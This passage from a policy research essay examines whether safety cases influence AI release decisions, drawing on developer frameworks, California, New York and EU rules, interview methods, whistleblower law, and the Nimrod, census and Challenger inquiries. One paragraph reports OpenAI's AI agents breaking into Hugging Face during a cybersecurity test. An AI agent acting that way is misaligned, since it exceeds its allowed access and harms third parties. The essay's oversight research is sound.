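The frameworks are more informative about how companies are supposed to decide. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the same twelve developers on 65 criteria. Overall scores were low, from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The developers did better on the criterion covering procedures for deciding whether to proceed with a model, with ten scoring at least 50%. Anthropic, OpenAI, G42, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon each scored 75% because they set out who decides and on what basis.

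If a developer's framework specifies who decides on a release and what test they must apply, an investigator can infer which records should exist. For example, if a senior executive must read a risk assessment before approving a model, the investigator can ask for the approval and for the assessment as it stood on the day of approval.

It is often much less clear who can stop a release. Stelling and colleagues found that many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like a pause, and don't make clear who has the final say or a veto. OpenAI scored 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, but its leadership could make decisions without the group. Only G42, based in the United Arab Emirates, had a dedicated management committee for risk. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, so they may have no auditor's file to request.

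Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had promised in writing by 2025, so the scores don't show whether a company followed its framework or how well it kept minutes. Several of the frameworks, including Anthropic's, have since changed.

### Who can demand the rest?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly covers finished documents. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Large developers must also review their safety framework every year and, if they change it materially, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

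A company can satisfy the first of these duties with a report written the night before the launch. *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, explains that developers must also submit regular summaries of their internal assessments of catastrophic risk. State officials can therefore see information that the public can't, though a summary contains much less than drafts or minutes would. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation.

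The version of the RAISE Act that New York legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep an unredacted safety protocol, with the dates of any revisions, for as long as the model was in use plus five years. The same period would have applied to test records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests. The state later amended the act to bring it closer to California's law, so anyone relying on these periods should check the current text.

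The European Union has broader powers under its AI Act, which lets the European Commission request documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. Developers can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice. According to Zhu, signatories must send the EU's AI Office each update to their safety framework within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. The AI Office therefore already has the documents it needs to check for silent revisions.

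Under the Code, signatories should also keep model documentation for ten years and give the AI Office a report on each high-risk model at about the time it goes on the market. In the report, the developer should explain why it considers the risks acceptable and how it decided to proceed. This is much closer to what a researcher studying influence needs than anything California requires. But it is the company's own account, written for a regulator, and the public is unlikely to see more than a summary.

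In an American lawsuit, each side can demand that the other hand over documents relevant to the dispute, including drafts, schedules and private messages. Advice from lawyers is usually exempt, and judges often let companies keep sensitive material from the public. A company's duty to preserve evidence generally begins when it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, so if a launch was uneventful, messages automatically deleted a month later may be lost.

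In the United States, congressional committees can subpoena documents and testimony without a lawsuit, and they can publish what they find. Their interests are political as well as factual, and a committee investigating an accident may request only records about the accident. Researchers using the published files should look for the original request, because it shows what the company had to search for.

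Accident investigations could still help with release decisions. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigation. A dated incident log would show what a company knew about a model's behaviour before it approved the next release.

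In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Unlike courts and committees, evaluators who are present before a decision could record what leaders intend to do if the safety case fails, before anyone knows whether it will. To be useful for this purpose, they would need to see launch schedules and commercial commitments as well as test results, keep their own dated notes, and have the right to publish without the company's approval. An evaluator who sees only the model and the finished safety case could say whether the argument is sound, but would know little more than the public about whether it changed the release.

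## What can interviews with the people involved establish?

Minutes might record that Harrow's leaders "discussed release options" but not whether anyone thought cancellation was possible. People who were in the room may remember whether anyone did, and may recall an objection that nobody wrote down. They may also know that the chief executive heard a two-minute summary of the safety case instead of reading it. Political scientists rely heavily on this kind of evidence. *Aligning Interviewing with Process Tracing* (Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo, 2024) found 183 articles in five leading journals that reported using process tracing, and 114 of them used interviews.

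Interviews are most useful for learning about motives and informal contacts. Ezequiel Gonzalez-Ocantos studied why Latin American judges began using international law to punish human rights crimes. Archives showed that campaign groups had taught the judges this law but contained little about the groups' motives, so he asked the few leaders who had planned the teaching. In another study, of how expert groups influence policy, interviews revealed dinner parties and private meetings that the written sources didn't mention. Interviews could likewise reveal that Harrow's head of safety won the argument over lunch, which the minutes wouldn't show.

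### Whom to interview

A random sample of Harrow's staff would show what a typical employee believes about the release, but would probably miss the few people who made the decision. Tansey (2007), in *Process Tracing and Elite Interviewing*, argued for non-probability sampling, in which the researcher chooses interviewees deliberately. Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo advise starting with people who took part in the events, then adding people who were close to them. They also warn against judging a study by its number of interviews, and compare two articles from the same journal, one based on more than 600 interviews and the other on 35. The smaller study was about a high-level decision that only a few people could describe, so several hundred more interviews might have added nothing.

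People whose job titles suggest they took part in a decision may not have done so. Anatoly Dobrynin was the Soviet ambassador in Washington during the Cuban Missile Crisis, but he took no part in the highest-level discussions and learned that the Soviet Union had put missiles in Cuba only after the Americans had found them. Similarly, a company's head of policy might explain every release to the press without having been involved in any of the decisions.

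For Harrow, a researcher would want at least these people:

| Person | What they can describe | What might distort their account |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | What the tests showed and who heard about it | Wanting the tests to have mattered |
| Author of the safety case | Gaps in the argument and requests to change it | Wanting the case to have mattered |
| Internal reviewer | Spoken objections, and whether rejection was a realistic option | Reluctance to admit to having had no real power |
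| Product manager | Promises to the partner and plans for a delay | Resentment of the safety team, or a wish to play down commercial pressure |
| Chief executive | What they read, and when they made up their mind | Reputation and legal risk |
| Someone who opposed the release | Arguments that the minutes leave out | Belief that losing the argument means nobody listened |
| Someone who has since left | How the company usually made such decisions | Old grievances, fading memories or shares in the company |

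A company that arranges the interviews is unlikely to suggest the last two. The researcher should give less weight to agreement among interviewees Harrow picked, just as with minutes Harrow picked.

It also helps to interview people in the order in which they became involved. When Oliver Kaplan studied how Colombian villages protected themselves during the civil war, he first asked villagers what they had done, then asked former fighters how they had reacted. By then he knew which events to raise and could recognise when a fighter left something out. At Harrow, the researcher would start with the evaluators and leave the chief executive until near the end, since there may be only one chance to interview the chief executive.

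### A ten-question protocol

The interviewee should give a chronology before seeing any documents, because someone who has just looked at an approval dated 24 March will probably build the story around that date. The interviewer should ask about particular meetings next and about reasons last, because by then the interviewee has committed to a version of events that the reasons have to fit.

| | Question | Link in the causal chain | Independent check |
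|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How did the model get from the end of training to its release? | All of them | A timeline built from records |
| 2 | What did you learn from the tests, and who told you? | Testing and write-up | Test logs and the internal report |
| 3 | What objections to the safety case did people raise aloud, and what changed afterwards? | Drafting and challenge | Edit history and another attendee |
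| 4 | When did you first see or hear any of the reasoning, and what did you do next? | Receipt | Calendar, file log and emails |
| 5 | What had the company promised its partner by then? | Alternatives | The contract and the partner's own account |
| 6 | Which options did people discuss on 24 March? | Alternatives | Papers for the meeting and cancellable bookings |
| 7 | From what date would a cancellation have surprised you? | Decision | Messages from around that date |
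| 8 | What would have stopped the release, and had it ever stopped an earlier one? | Decision | Records of earlier models |
| 9 | Where did the limit of 200 questions a day come from? | Implementation | Engineers' change records |
| 10 | Why did the company release this model to these customers at this time? | Decision | The answers to questions 1–9, and what the person wrote at the time |

The first question is deliberately vague. In his research on judges, Gonzalez-Ocantos opened one interview by asking how the judge had thought about human rights cases in the 1990s. The judge replied that good legal arguments had been lacking and that campaign groups had later supplied them, which was Gonzalez-Ocantos's own theory. The answer was stronger evidence for the theory because the question hadn't suggested it. For the same reason, the invitation to Harrow's staff should describe a study of how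 the company released the model, without mentioning the safety case's influence.

Question 5 is there because people may not mention a rival explanation unless someone asks. Juan Masullo studied why some Colombian villages refused to cooperate with armed groups. In his first interviews, most villagers didn't say that a particular violent event had triggered the decision, but he hadn't asked about one. He went back and asked, and only then treated their answers as evidence against a trigger. Similarly, if nobody at Harrow mentions the commercial partner, that is little evidence against the partner's influence until the researcher has asked about it.

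Question 7 is meant to establish when the decision was really made. A product manager might say "late January" while a reviewer says "the morning of the meeting". Both could be honest, and the difference would suggest that the reviewers believed they had a veto that the product team didn't take seriously. The second half of question 8 matters because anyone can easily say that a failed safety case would have stopped the release. The claim would be more believable if Harrow had held back an earlier model because its safety case failed.

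Once the interviewee has answered, the researcher can show them the documents and ask about any conflicts with their answers. Sometimes the minutes will turn out to be wrong. Each important claim still needs a source that doesn't depend on the interviewee.

### How honest people get their own reasons wrong

A chief executive's answer to "Did the safety case influence you?" is weak evidence. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed psychology experiments and concluded that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. People often explain a choice by naming a plausible cause, which will be right if the real cause was both noticeable and plausible, but wrong if it was neither. A safety case is a very plausible reason for releasing a model, so an honest chief executive might name it even if it made no difference.

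People also misremember what they used to think. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell in which people wrote an essay against their own opinion. People who do this without much outside pressure tend to move towards the essay's view. When Bem and McConnell asked such people what they had believed a week earlier, they reported their new opinion. Writing a safety case is similar. A member of Harrow's team who doubted the model in early March, then spent two weeks arguing that it was safe, might sincerely recall having supported the release all along. An email from the first week of March would be better evidence of the doubt.

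Critics thought Nisbett and Wilson had gone too far. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that many of the experiments had misled people about what was going on, and that it would be more useful to ask when people can report their thinking accurately. Release decisions are in some ways easier to report accurately, because people discuss them at length and tell one another their reasons. But in later experiments, people who described their thinking only after finishing a task forgot or made up a substantial part of it, and an interview may take place a year after the release.

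In hindsight, people also tend to remember their doubts as smaller than they were if the launch went well, and to remember clear warnings if it went badly. Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo cite Mario Small and Jenna Cook's list of five dangers in asking people about their motives: deception, faulty recall, making an action sound more reasonable than it was, treating it as more deliberate than it was, and reducing several motives to one. The last is a particular risk for Harrow, because someone asked for "the reason" for the release may leave out either the contract or the safety case.

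These errors affect people's explanations more than their recall of simple facts. The chief executive may be wrong about why a passage was persuasive but is less likely to be wrong about having phoned the head of sales after reading it. A researcher can also check whether the call took place.

### Loyalty, grievance and admissions

Current employees may want to protect their colleagues, and former ones may own shares whose value depends on the company's reputation. People who left after a dispute may be eager to show that leaders ignored them. These motives don't make a statement false. If an angry former evaluator says that leaders approved the model before the tests ended, the researcher can check the date of the approval and the date the tests ended.

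As with a company's own statements, admissions that could harm the speaker deserve more weight. Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo give the example of a pilot who survives a plane crash and tells investigators that he caused it on purpose. He is in a position to know and has strong reason to deny it. The judges in Gonzalez-Ocantos's study admitted that they had once known little international law and had learned it from groups that were also parties to their cases. Those admissions were embarrassing, so the judges had little reason to invent them.

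Whether a statement is an admission depends on who makes it. "The safety case changed nothing" is an admission from the person who wrote the case, but not from a former colleague who is campaigning against Harrow, because it helps the campaign. If that former colleague concedes that leaders delayed the launch because of the case, the concession is stronger evidence than the same statement from Harrow's press office.

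Confidentiality agreements and legal advice can affect whether people talk and what they say, so a refusal to talk is weak evidence. Anonymity helps, but if only four people attended a meeting, a quotation from "someone present" may identify the speaker to the other three. Researchers should agree with interviewees in advance which details to leave out, and shouldn't promise that a court could never demand their notes.

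### Did the decision-maker understand the safety case?

If the chief executive claims that the safety case's argument was persuasive, a researcher can ask what it was. In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues published a method for this in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They worry that developers now work so fast, and use AI to write so many documents, that having a safety case no longer shows that anyone understands it.

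They want a decision-maker to understand four things:

- the safety justification, meaning the claims, argument and evidence
- the system and the setting in which people will use it
- the decision itself, including what follows if it is wrong
- why the organisation is making this decision and not some other one

The decision-maker should be able to reason about each one, explain it, predict how it would change if the facts changed, challenge it and revise it. They would then write a Personal Understanding Statement, separating what they can personally defend from what they take on trust. They would also list what they don't understand and note whether the decision depends on it. Proposed tests include explaining the argument without notes and finding an error that an expert has planted in the case.

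Barrett and colleagues tried the method on two scenarios. In the first, a team of four spent 12 weeks playing roles at RobotCorp, an imaginary maker of robots that work alongside people. RobotCorp wanted to use Gemini 2.5 to write code for its products. The team hoped to build on Google DeepMind's scheming safety case but found problems it could not fix. The team limited the model to product development, designed extra controls and changed the decision from whether to use the model to whether to pay for more controls and evidence. In one statement, the team recorded that it did not understand at all what declining or delaying would cost, or where the case's 1-in-10,000 risk target came from, even though the decision depended on both.

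For the second scenario, they sketched how the method would apply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and to the treaty against building superintelligence that the two propose. This tested the method on a case with extreme stakes and very uncertain evidence. They concluded that the method still applied, although it had to rely more on theory and analogy than on measurements. They also suspected that nobody could answer every serious objection to the book's argument.

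Both trials are limited evidence that the method works, because the people who developed it also judged it, RobotCorp had no real customers waiting, and nobody took the tests of understanding.

Some of the test questions would still improve an interview, including which claims could be removed from the safety case without changing the decision, and what the developer would have lost by delaying. If Harrow's chief executive would have approved the same release without the section on repeat accounts, that section didn't influence the decision. Leaders who seriously considered waiting should have at least a rough idea of what they would have lost.

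Barrett and colleagues designed the method to judge whether a decision-maker understands enough, but a person can understand an argument without acting on it. A chief executive who explains the case well may have studied it for a press conference after the launch. One who can't explain it probably wasn't persuaded by reading it, but may have refused to approve the release until reviewers accepted it, which is enough for influence under the gating account. Answers recorded before the approval would be much more useful than answers given a year later.

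### What whistleblowers can tell a researcher

Whistleblower laws don't generally free employees to talk to researchers. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) lists who may receive a protected disclosure under SB 53, the main law in California. The list includes the state attorney general, federal authorities, people with authority over the employee at the company, and authorised investigators, but not academics or journalists. Companies can't use contracts to block protected disclosures, but an interview about a release may not qualify as one.

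Legal protection also depends on what an employee discloses. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that all employees are protected when they report violations of the act, but only "covered employees", whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, are protected when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no rule. Suppose a product manager knows that Harrow fixed its launch date in January and never meant to move it. This could be the best available evidence for the justification account, but it may reveal neither a violation nor a catastrophic risk. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* argues that, even under this law, companies could legally have disciplined, sued or fired many of the insiders who have already spoken out.

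Internal reports could be more informative than public statements. California law requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, the company must update the employee every month and share reports and responses at least quarterly with its officers and directors, except those accused in the report. These records could show when somebody raised an objection and when directors heard about it, but not whether it changed their minds. Researchers have no right under the law to see them.

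A proposed federal law would protect current staff, as well as former employees and contractors, who disclose security weaknesses, breaches of federal law or failures to respond to specific dangers. It might not protect someone who reveals only that leaders made up their minds early. The bill was still pending in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), after Senator Chuck Grassley tried to speed it through the Senate in September.

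Potential interviewees may soon have another reason to stay quiet. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers who will lead congressional committees from January have promised to investigate technology companies, including AI developers. A lawyer whose client might have to testify under oath would probably advise against giving a researcher an informal account first.

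## What have inquiries outside AI established with full access to the record?

A researcher who depends on volunteers and published documents will probably never see all of a release decision. Courts and public inquiries sometimes see nearly all of a decision, because they can obtain internal papers and question the people who wrote them. They have investigated a British military aircraft that stayed in service with a fire hazard, the American government's attempt to add a question to its census, and the last launch of the space shuttle Challenger. In all three cases, officials had written down their reasoning, and investigators could compare it with what people had said and done in private.

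### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot air duct. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the wider causes for the British government and reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary calls the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concludes that a careful one would have prevented the loss (reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*).

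The decision to keep the Nimrod flying was not made on any particular day. The aircraft had been in service since 1969. Safety cases became compulsory for British military aircraft in September 2002, after work on the Nimrod's had begun. BAE Systems, a defence manufacturer, carried out the first two phases and a project team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third, with QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to *normalisation of deviance* in the London Review of Books. The ministry's team graded the fire risk from the duct, listed as Hazard 73, as "Tolerable". On paper, the Nimrod could keep flying because three organisations had looked for its dangers and accepted those that remained.

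Haddon-Cave had no statutory powers and worked on ministry premises, but Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* describes an investigation of about 20 months that drew on thousands of documents and hundreds of witnesses.

The internal papers showed that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard 73 was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left unresolved. The ministry's team had put a relatively junior person in charge and failed to read the company's reports carefully. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the reports.

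From this and other evidence, *The Nimrod Review* inferred that the people involved had treated the safety case as paperwork and had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The inference is persuasive because three organisations with different duties all neglected the same task. If any of them had thought the analysis might reveal a fatal flaw, somebody would surely have read it. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes the outcome as an exercise in documentation rather than analysis, and Haddon-Cave (2017) later told the nuclear industry that prior assumptions of safety were a common fault in safety cases.

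Overwork could also explain some of this behaviour, since overworked people sign things they haven't read. The Review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction* describes how the part of the ministry responsible for supporting aircraft in service was trying to cut its costs by 20% over about five years. But in November 2004, about four months before the team completed the safety case, a duct of the type covered by Hazard 73 ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. People who were short of time but unsure about the aircraft would have had every reason to go back to that hazard first. The team still graded it as tolerable, which is easier to understand if they already believed that the aircraft was safe.

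The Nimrod was flying before work on its safety case began, and it kept flying during that work and afterwards. Nobody made its continued service depend on the result. SKYbrary's *Nimrod Review* therefore overstates the case's influence when it says that the case resulted in the aircraft's continued operation.

A worse finding might still have led to action. George Baber, who led the ministry's team, said that the team had graded an explosion in that part of the aircraft as "improbable" and that a higher grade would have warranted further action, according to Army Technology. Baber had his own reputation to consider, but the Review also concluded that a proper safety case would have led people to deal with the hazard. This is an unusual form of the justification account. The safety case found nothing worrying because its writers' confidence in the aircraft kept them from finding it, so nobody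 had to overrule the case or order a reassuring one.

Before the accident, an outsider could have known that the Nimrod had flown for decades before it had a safety case, so the original decision to fly it did not rest on the case. The outsider could also have known that the case had an independent adviser and that three organisations had approved it, but not that two of them had barely looked at the work.

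Even an official proceeding can miss most of this. Haddon-Cave found little useful factual evidence in the coroner's inquest into the deaths. The coroner accused the ministry of a "cavalier approach to safety". Haddon-Cave called this unjustified because he blamed the ministry's structure, culture and procedures rather than indifference.

### The census citizenship question

In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the US Secretary of Commerce, announced that the 2020 census would ask every household about citizenship, which no census had done since 1950. He wrote in a memo that the Department of Justice had requested the question because it needed detailed citizenship data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which prohibits racial discrimination in voting. States, cities and campaign groups sued to stop him, arguing, among other things, that this was not his real reason. Their case reached the US Supreme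 Court as *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019).

Anyone who compared the public request with the decision would have found that they matched closely. The Justice Department asked for the question in a December 2017 letter. The Census Bureau then analysed several ways of supplying the data, and three months after the request Ross chose an option that included what the Justice Department wanted. The memo linked his decision to the request.

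In June 2018 the government gave the trial court the papers Ross had supposedly considered. Soon afterwards it added a memo in which Ross said he had begun considering the question in early 2017 and had asked whether the Justice Department would request it. The challengers argued the file must be incomplete, and the judge agreed. The two sides then added more than 12,000 pages of internal material. The judge also allowed the challengers to question officials under oath, although the Supreme Court blocked them from questioning Ross.

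| When | What happened inside the government | What the public record suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | About a week after taking office, Ross takes steps to bring back the question, with no mention of voting rights | Nothing |
| May 2017 | Ross emails his staff that he is mystified by the lack of progress on his months-old request, and his policy director replies that they need to get the Justice Department to ask | Nothing |
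| Mid-2017 | Commerce staff approach the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office within the Justice Department, without success | Nothing |
| September 2017 | Ross contacts the Attorney General, and the Justice Department's civil rights staff become interested | Nothing |
| December 2017 | The Justice Department sends its request, after Commerce staff have contributed to it | The Justice Department needs the data |
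| March 2018 | Ross approves the question | Ross is responding to the request |

Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that the voting-rights reason "seems to have been contrived". He did not base this only on Ross's early interest in the question. Officials often take office already favouring a policy and then look for support for it, and Roberts saw nothing improper in that. He also held that a court may not reject an official's stated reason just because the official may also have had unstated ones.

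But Ross had given only one reason, enforcing voting rights, and his staff had looked for any agency willing to make the request before they settled on that reason. They started with immigration officials, an unlikely choice for a department that wanted to help enforce voting rights. The Justice Department also turned down the Census Bureau's offer to discuss other ways of getting the data, which is odd if it needed the data. In process-tracing terms, the claim that the request caused the decision failed a hoop test, because Ross was trying to add the question before anyone had requested it.

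The justices ruled separately on whether the reasoning was sound and whether it influenced the decision. Willamette Law Online's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) shows that only Roberts was in the majority on both. He and four conservative justices held that the evidence before Ross was good enough to support his choice to add the question, while he and the four liberal justices held that the reason Ross gave did not explain that choice.

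The Court rejected Ross's explanation but never established the real reason. By the time it ruled, the challengers had found new evidence in the files of a dead Republican strategist, who had written that citizenship data would help his party when states redrew electoral districts. NWPB's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question Blocked For Now From 2020 Census* reports that the challengers asked the justices to send the case back to a lower court, if necessary, to examine this evidence. The ruling did not rely on it, and the government gave up on the citizenship question in July 2019.

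Four justices objected to looking behind the stated reason. Clarence Thomas, joined by Neil Gorsuch and Brett Kavanaugh, argued that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action only because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate explanation. He thought judges should presume that officials act honestly unless strong evidence shows otherwise. In his view, Ross could have favoured the question, looked for an agency that needed the data and found one. He wrote that a judge already inclined to distrust Ross could arrange the same facts to look like a conspiracy.

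Samuel Alito went further, writing that judges had "no authority to stick [their] nose into" whether Ross's reasons were his real ones (quoted in WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt*). His objection is to courts asking the question, so a historian or political scientist can still ask it.

Thomas's corkboard objection is a more serious problem for researchers, since anyone with 12,000 pages can pick out a suspicious-looking sequence. The best reply is to compare what people did with what they would have done if his innocent version were true. If the Justice Department had needed the data, it could have asked without months of prompting, and it should have welcomed the Bureau's offer to talk. Its conduct fits Thomas's version badly, though Ross may have come to believe in the voting-rights reason by the time he signed the memo.

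Without the lawsuit, outsiders would have had little besides a request and a memo agreeing to it. Congress also struggled to get more, and in June 2019 a House committee voted to hold Ross and the Attorney General in contempt for failing to produce emails and other documents about the question.

### The Challenger launch

The organisational failures behind the Nimrod accident reminded Haddon-Cave of NASA's. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) described the RAF's tolerance of fuel leaks as "normalization of deviance". The sociologist Diane Vaughan had coined the phrase to explain the Challenger launch. Her research is unusually helpful here because an official commission had already read much the same record and explained the launch differently.

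The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in the cold, letting hot gas escape through a joint in one of the booster rockets. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised NASA in a conference call not to launch with the seals below 53°F (12°C), the lowest seal temperature on any previous flight, and the forecast was far colder than that.

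NASA managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center criticised the engineers' data, and one of them asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April to launch. Thiokol's managers left the call for about half an hour. During the break, a senior manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers came back and recommended launching. In a fax to NASA that night, they called the temperature data inconclusive and argued that the seals had a margin of safety, with a second seal as backup.

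President Reagan appointed a commission, chaired by former Secretary of State William Rogers, to investigate. It interviewed more than 160 people and collected over 122,000 pages of documents. It learned of the engineers' objections early because Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager who had opposed the launch, spoke up at a closed session.

The Rogers Commission concluded in its June 1986 report that Thiokol's management had changed its position at Marshall's urging, and against its own engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. The commission described the pressure to fly more often, and found that NASA had placed a formal restriction on launches in 1985 because of damaged seals and that a manager had then waived it for every flight that followed. Many people took this to mean that managers had knowingly risked the astronauts' lives to keep to a schedule.

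Vaughan expected to find something similar when she began the research for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), and the waivers looked to her like rule-breaking. She changed her mind after reading the documents in the order in which people at NASA had encountered the problem, starting with the first seal damage in 1981.

She reconstructed a gradual process. After the shuttle's second flight, engineers found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring, which the design did not allow for. They analysed the damage, concluded that the seal still had a margin of safety and recommended flying again. Similar damage on later flights fell within the range they had learned to expect, and when worse damage appeared, they did more analysis and extended the range. By 1986, engineers and managers were accepting damage that would have alarmed them five years earlier, and they had a technical reason at each step.

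*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) uses the Challenger disaster as an example of an organisation failing to put together what its people knew about a risk. Various people at NASA and its contractors knew of the problem with the seals. That knowledge can't show whether managers consciously took a terrible risk or had come to see the risk as normal, because it fits both explanations, and Vaughan relied on more specific evidence.

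The waivers were an official NASA procedure that required managers to record the problem and their reasons for flying anyway, and other people reviewed these records. Someone knowingly breaking a safety rule would be more likely to hide it. The engineers had also accepted the earlier flights. Roger Boisjoly, one of the strongest opponents of the launch, had warned in a July 1985 memo that a seal failure could cost lives, but Vaughan noted that he and his colleagues had not tried to stop the shuttle from flying until the night before the accident. If only managers had accepted the damage, commercial pressure would be the more likely explanation.

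Managers also had a reason not to gamble deliberately, because losing a shuttle would harm the schedule far more than another delay. NASA had postponed Challenger the previous day over a faulty hatch fitting and then strong crosswinds. That postponement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the crosswinds exceeded a written limit, whereas the engineers had proposed the 53-degree limit only that evening, so managers could dispute it.

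The half-hour break is harder to reconcile with Vaughan's account. She attributed the hostile questions to NASA's normal insistence on numbers, and the engineers' numbers did complicate their argument, since a seal had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. But Thiokol witnesses told the Commission that they usually had to prove a launch was safe, and this time they felt they had to prove it was unsafe. The remark about hats is strong evidence that a manager wanted the head of engineering to consider something besides engineering.

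The evidence supports Vaughan on the years before the launch and the Commission on much of what happened that night. The managers probably didn't believe they were gambling with seven lives. They had become used to damaged seals, and when they were warned, they also had a customer to please.

A senior Marshall engineer said during the call that he would not launch against the contractor's recommendation, so the launch seems to have depended on Thiokol's approval. Thiokol then reversed its recommendation using essentially the same data. The requirement for a favourable safety argument could have stopped the launch, but Thiokol wrote the argument to let it go ahead. According to the Commission, the NASA officials who gave the final approval never heard about the engineers' objections, so those objections could not have influenced them.

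The public could have seen that NASA kept postponing the Challenger launch and that the weather was unusually cold. Someone who later obtained only the contractor's final fax would have seen a recommendation to launch. The engineers' earlier charts recommended against it, which shows that the contractor reversed its position within half an hour. Nobody recorded the discussion in between, so even a presidential commission had to rely on the memories of the people in the room.

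### What would an AI developer have on file?

The most important evidence in these inquiries was mostly routine paperwork and messages, and an AI developer could easily have similar records.

| Evidence in the inquiry | Possible counterpart at an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Nimrod hazards left open and unclassified | Unanswered comments on a draft safety case, or planned tests that nobody ran |
| Approval of Nimrod reports that the adviser had not read | A reviewer's sign-off with no record of the reviewer opening the file |
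| The search for an agency to request the census question | Messages asking several teams or outside experts for a supportive finding after leaders have chosen a launch date |
| The Justice Department's lack of interest in other ways to get the data | Leaders who ask for a safety case but never ask about its results |
| Thiokol's two recommendations on the same evening | Two versions of a safety case that reach opposite conclusions from the same test results |
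| NASA's waivers over several flights | Recorded exceptions to a safety framework over several models |

The last of these may be the hardest to find. Vaughan could tell that managers had accepted the damage openly because NASA required them to file a waiver each time. If a developer's framework lets executives accept a risk at their own discretion, they may never have to record an exception. A researcher would then struggle to tell whether people had stopped seeing something as a risk or had quietly decided to ignore it.

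In other respects, gradual acceptance should be easier to study at an AI developer than at NASA. Developers release models every few months and revise their safety frameworks nearly as often, so anyone with Zhu's collection of framework versions can check whether a threshold moved each time a model approached it. The shuttle record suggests looking next in the internal files for how each change began. If technical staff argued for the new threshold before anyone mentioned a launch, that would fit Vaughan's explanation. The threshold probably moved to suit the release if a product manager asked for it and the technical argument came afterwards.

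The "safe anyway" assumption is close to assuming that a new system is safe because a similar one was. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing persuaded regulators to accept a new subsystem on its 737 MAX because it had worked well on a military tanker, although the airliner's version differed in important ways. AI developers can reason similarly from one model to the next, as Google did when it cited tests on Gemini 2.0 as grounds for confidence in Gemini 2.5. Such reasoning can be sensible. To find out whether the assumption decided the result in advance, a researcher could ask whether the team reconsidered it after the first test result that didn't fit, as the Nimrod team should have done after the duct ruptured on XV227.

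The census case would be the hardest to repeat. American law required the Commerce Department to explain its decision, the department gave a single reason, and a judge could order it to hand over its files. Few laws require an AI company to explain publicly why it released a model, and a company that does explain can cite customer demand and competition alongside safety. If the company had already admitted that the launch date mattered, emails about the date would do little to discredit its explanation.

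## What does the public record show about AI releases that went ahead?

An AI company nearly always has commercial reasons to release a model it has spent months building, so a safety assessment that also supports the release is weak evidence that the assessment influenced the decision. A researcher needs to find a change to the company's original plan, such as a later release date, a smaller group of users or an expensive added safeguard. The public record on Gemini 2.5 Pro shows no such change that anyone could connect to its safety case.

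Two other releases left more evidence. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 after tests that some of its staff considered rushed. A year later, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had ever used, eight days after narrowing one of the standards those safeguards had to meet.

### GPT-4o

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and began offering it in ChatGPT the same day. The model had no safety case in the full sense. Under the Preparedness Framework as it stood then, OpenAI scored the model's dangerous abilities in four areas and could release it only if every score was "medium" or lower with safeguards in place.

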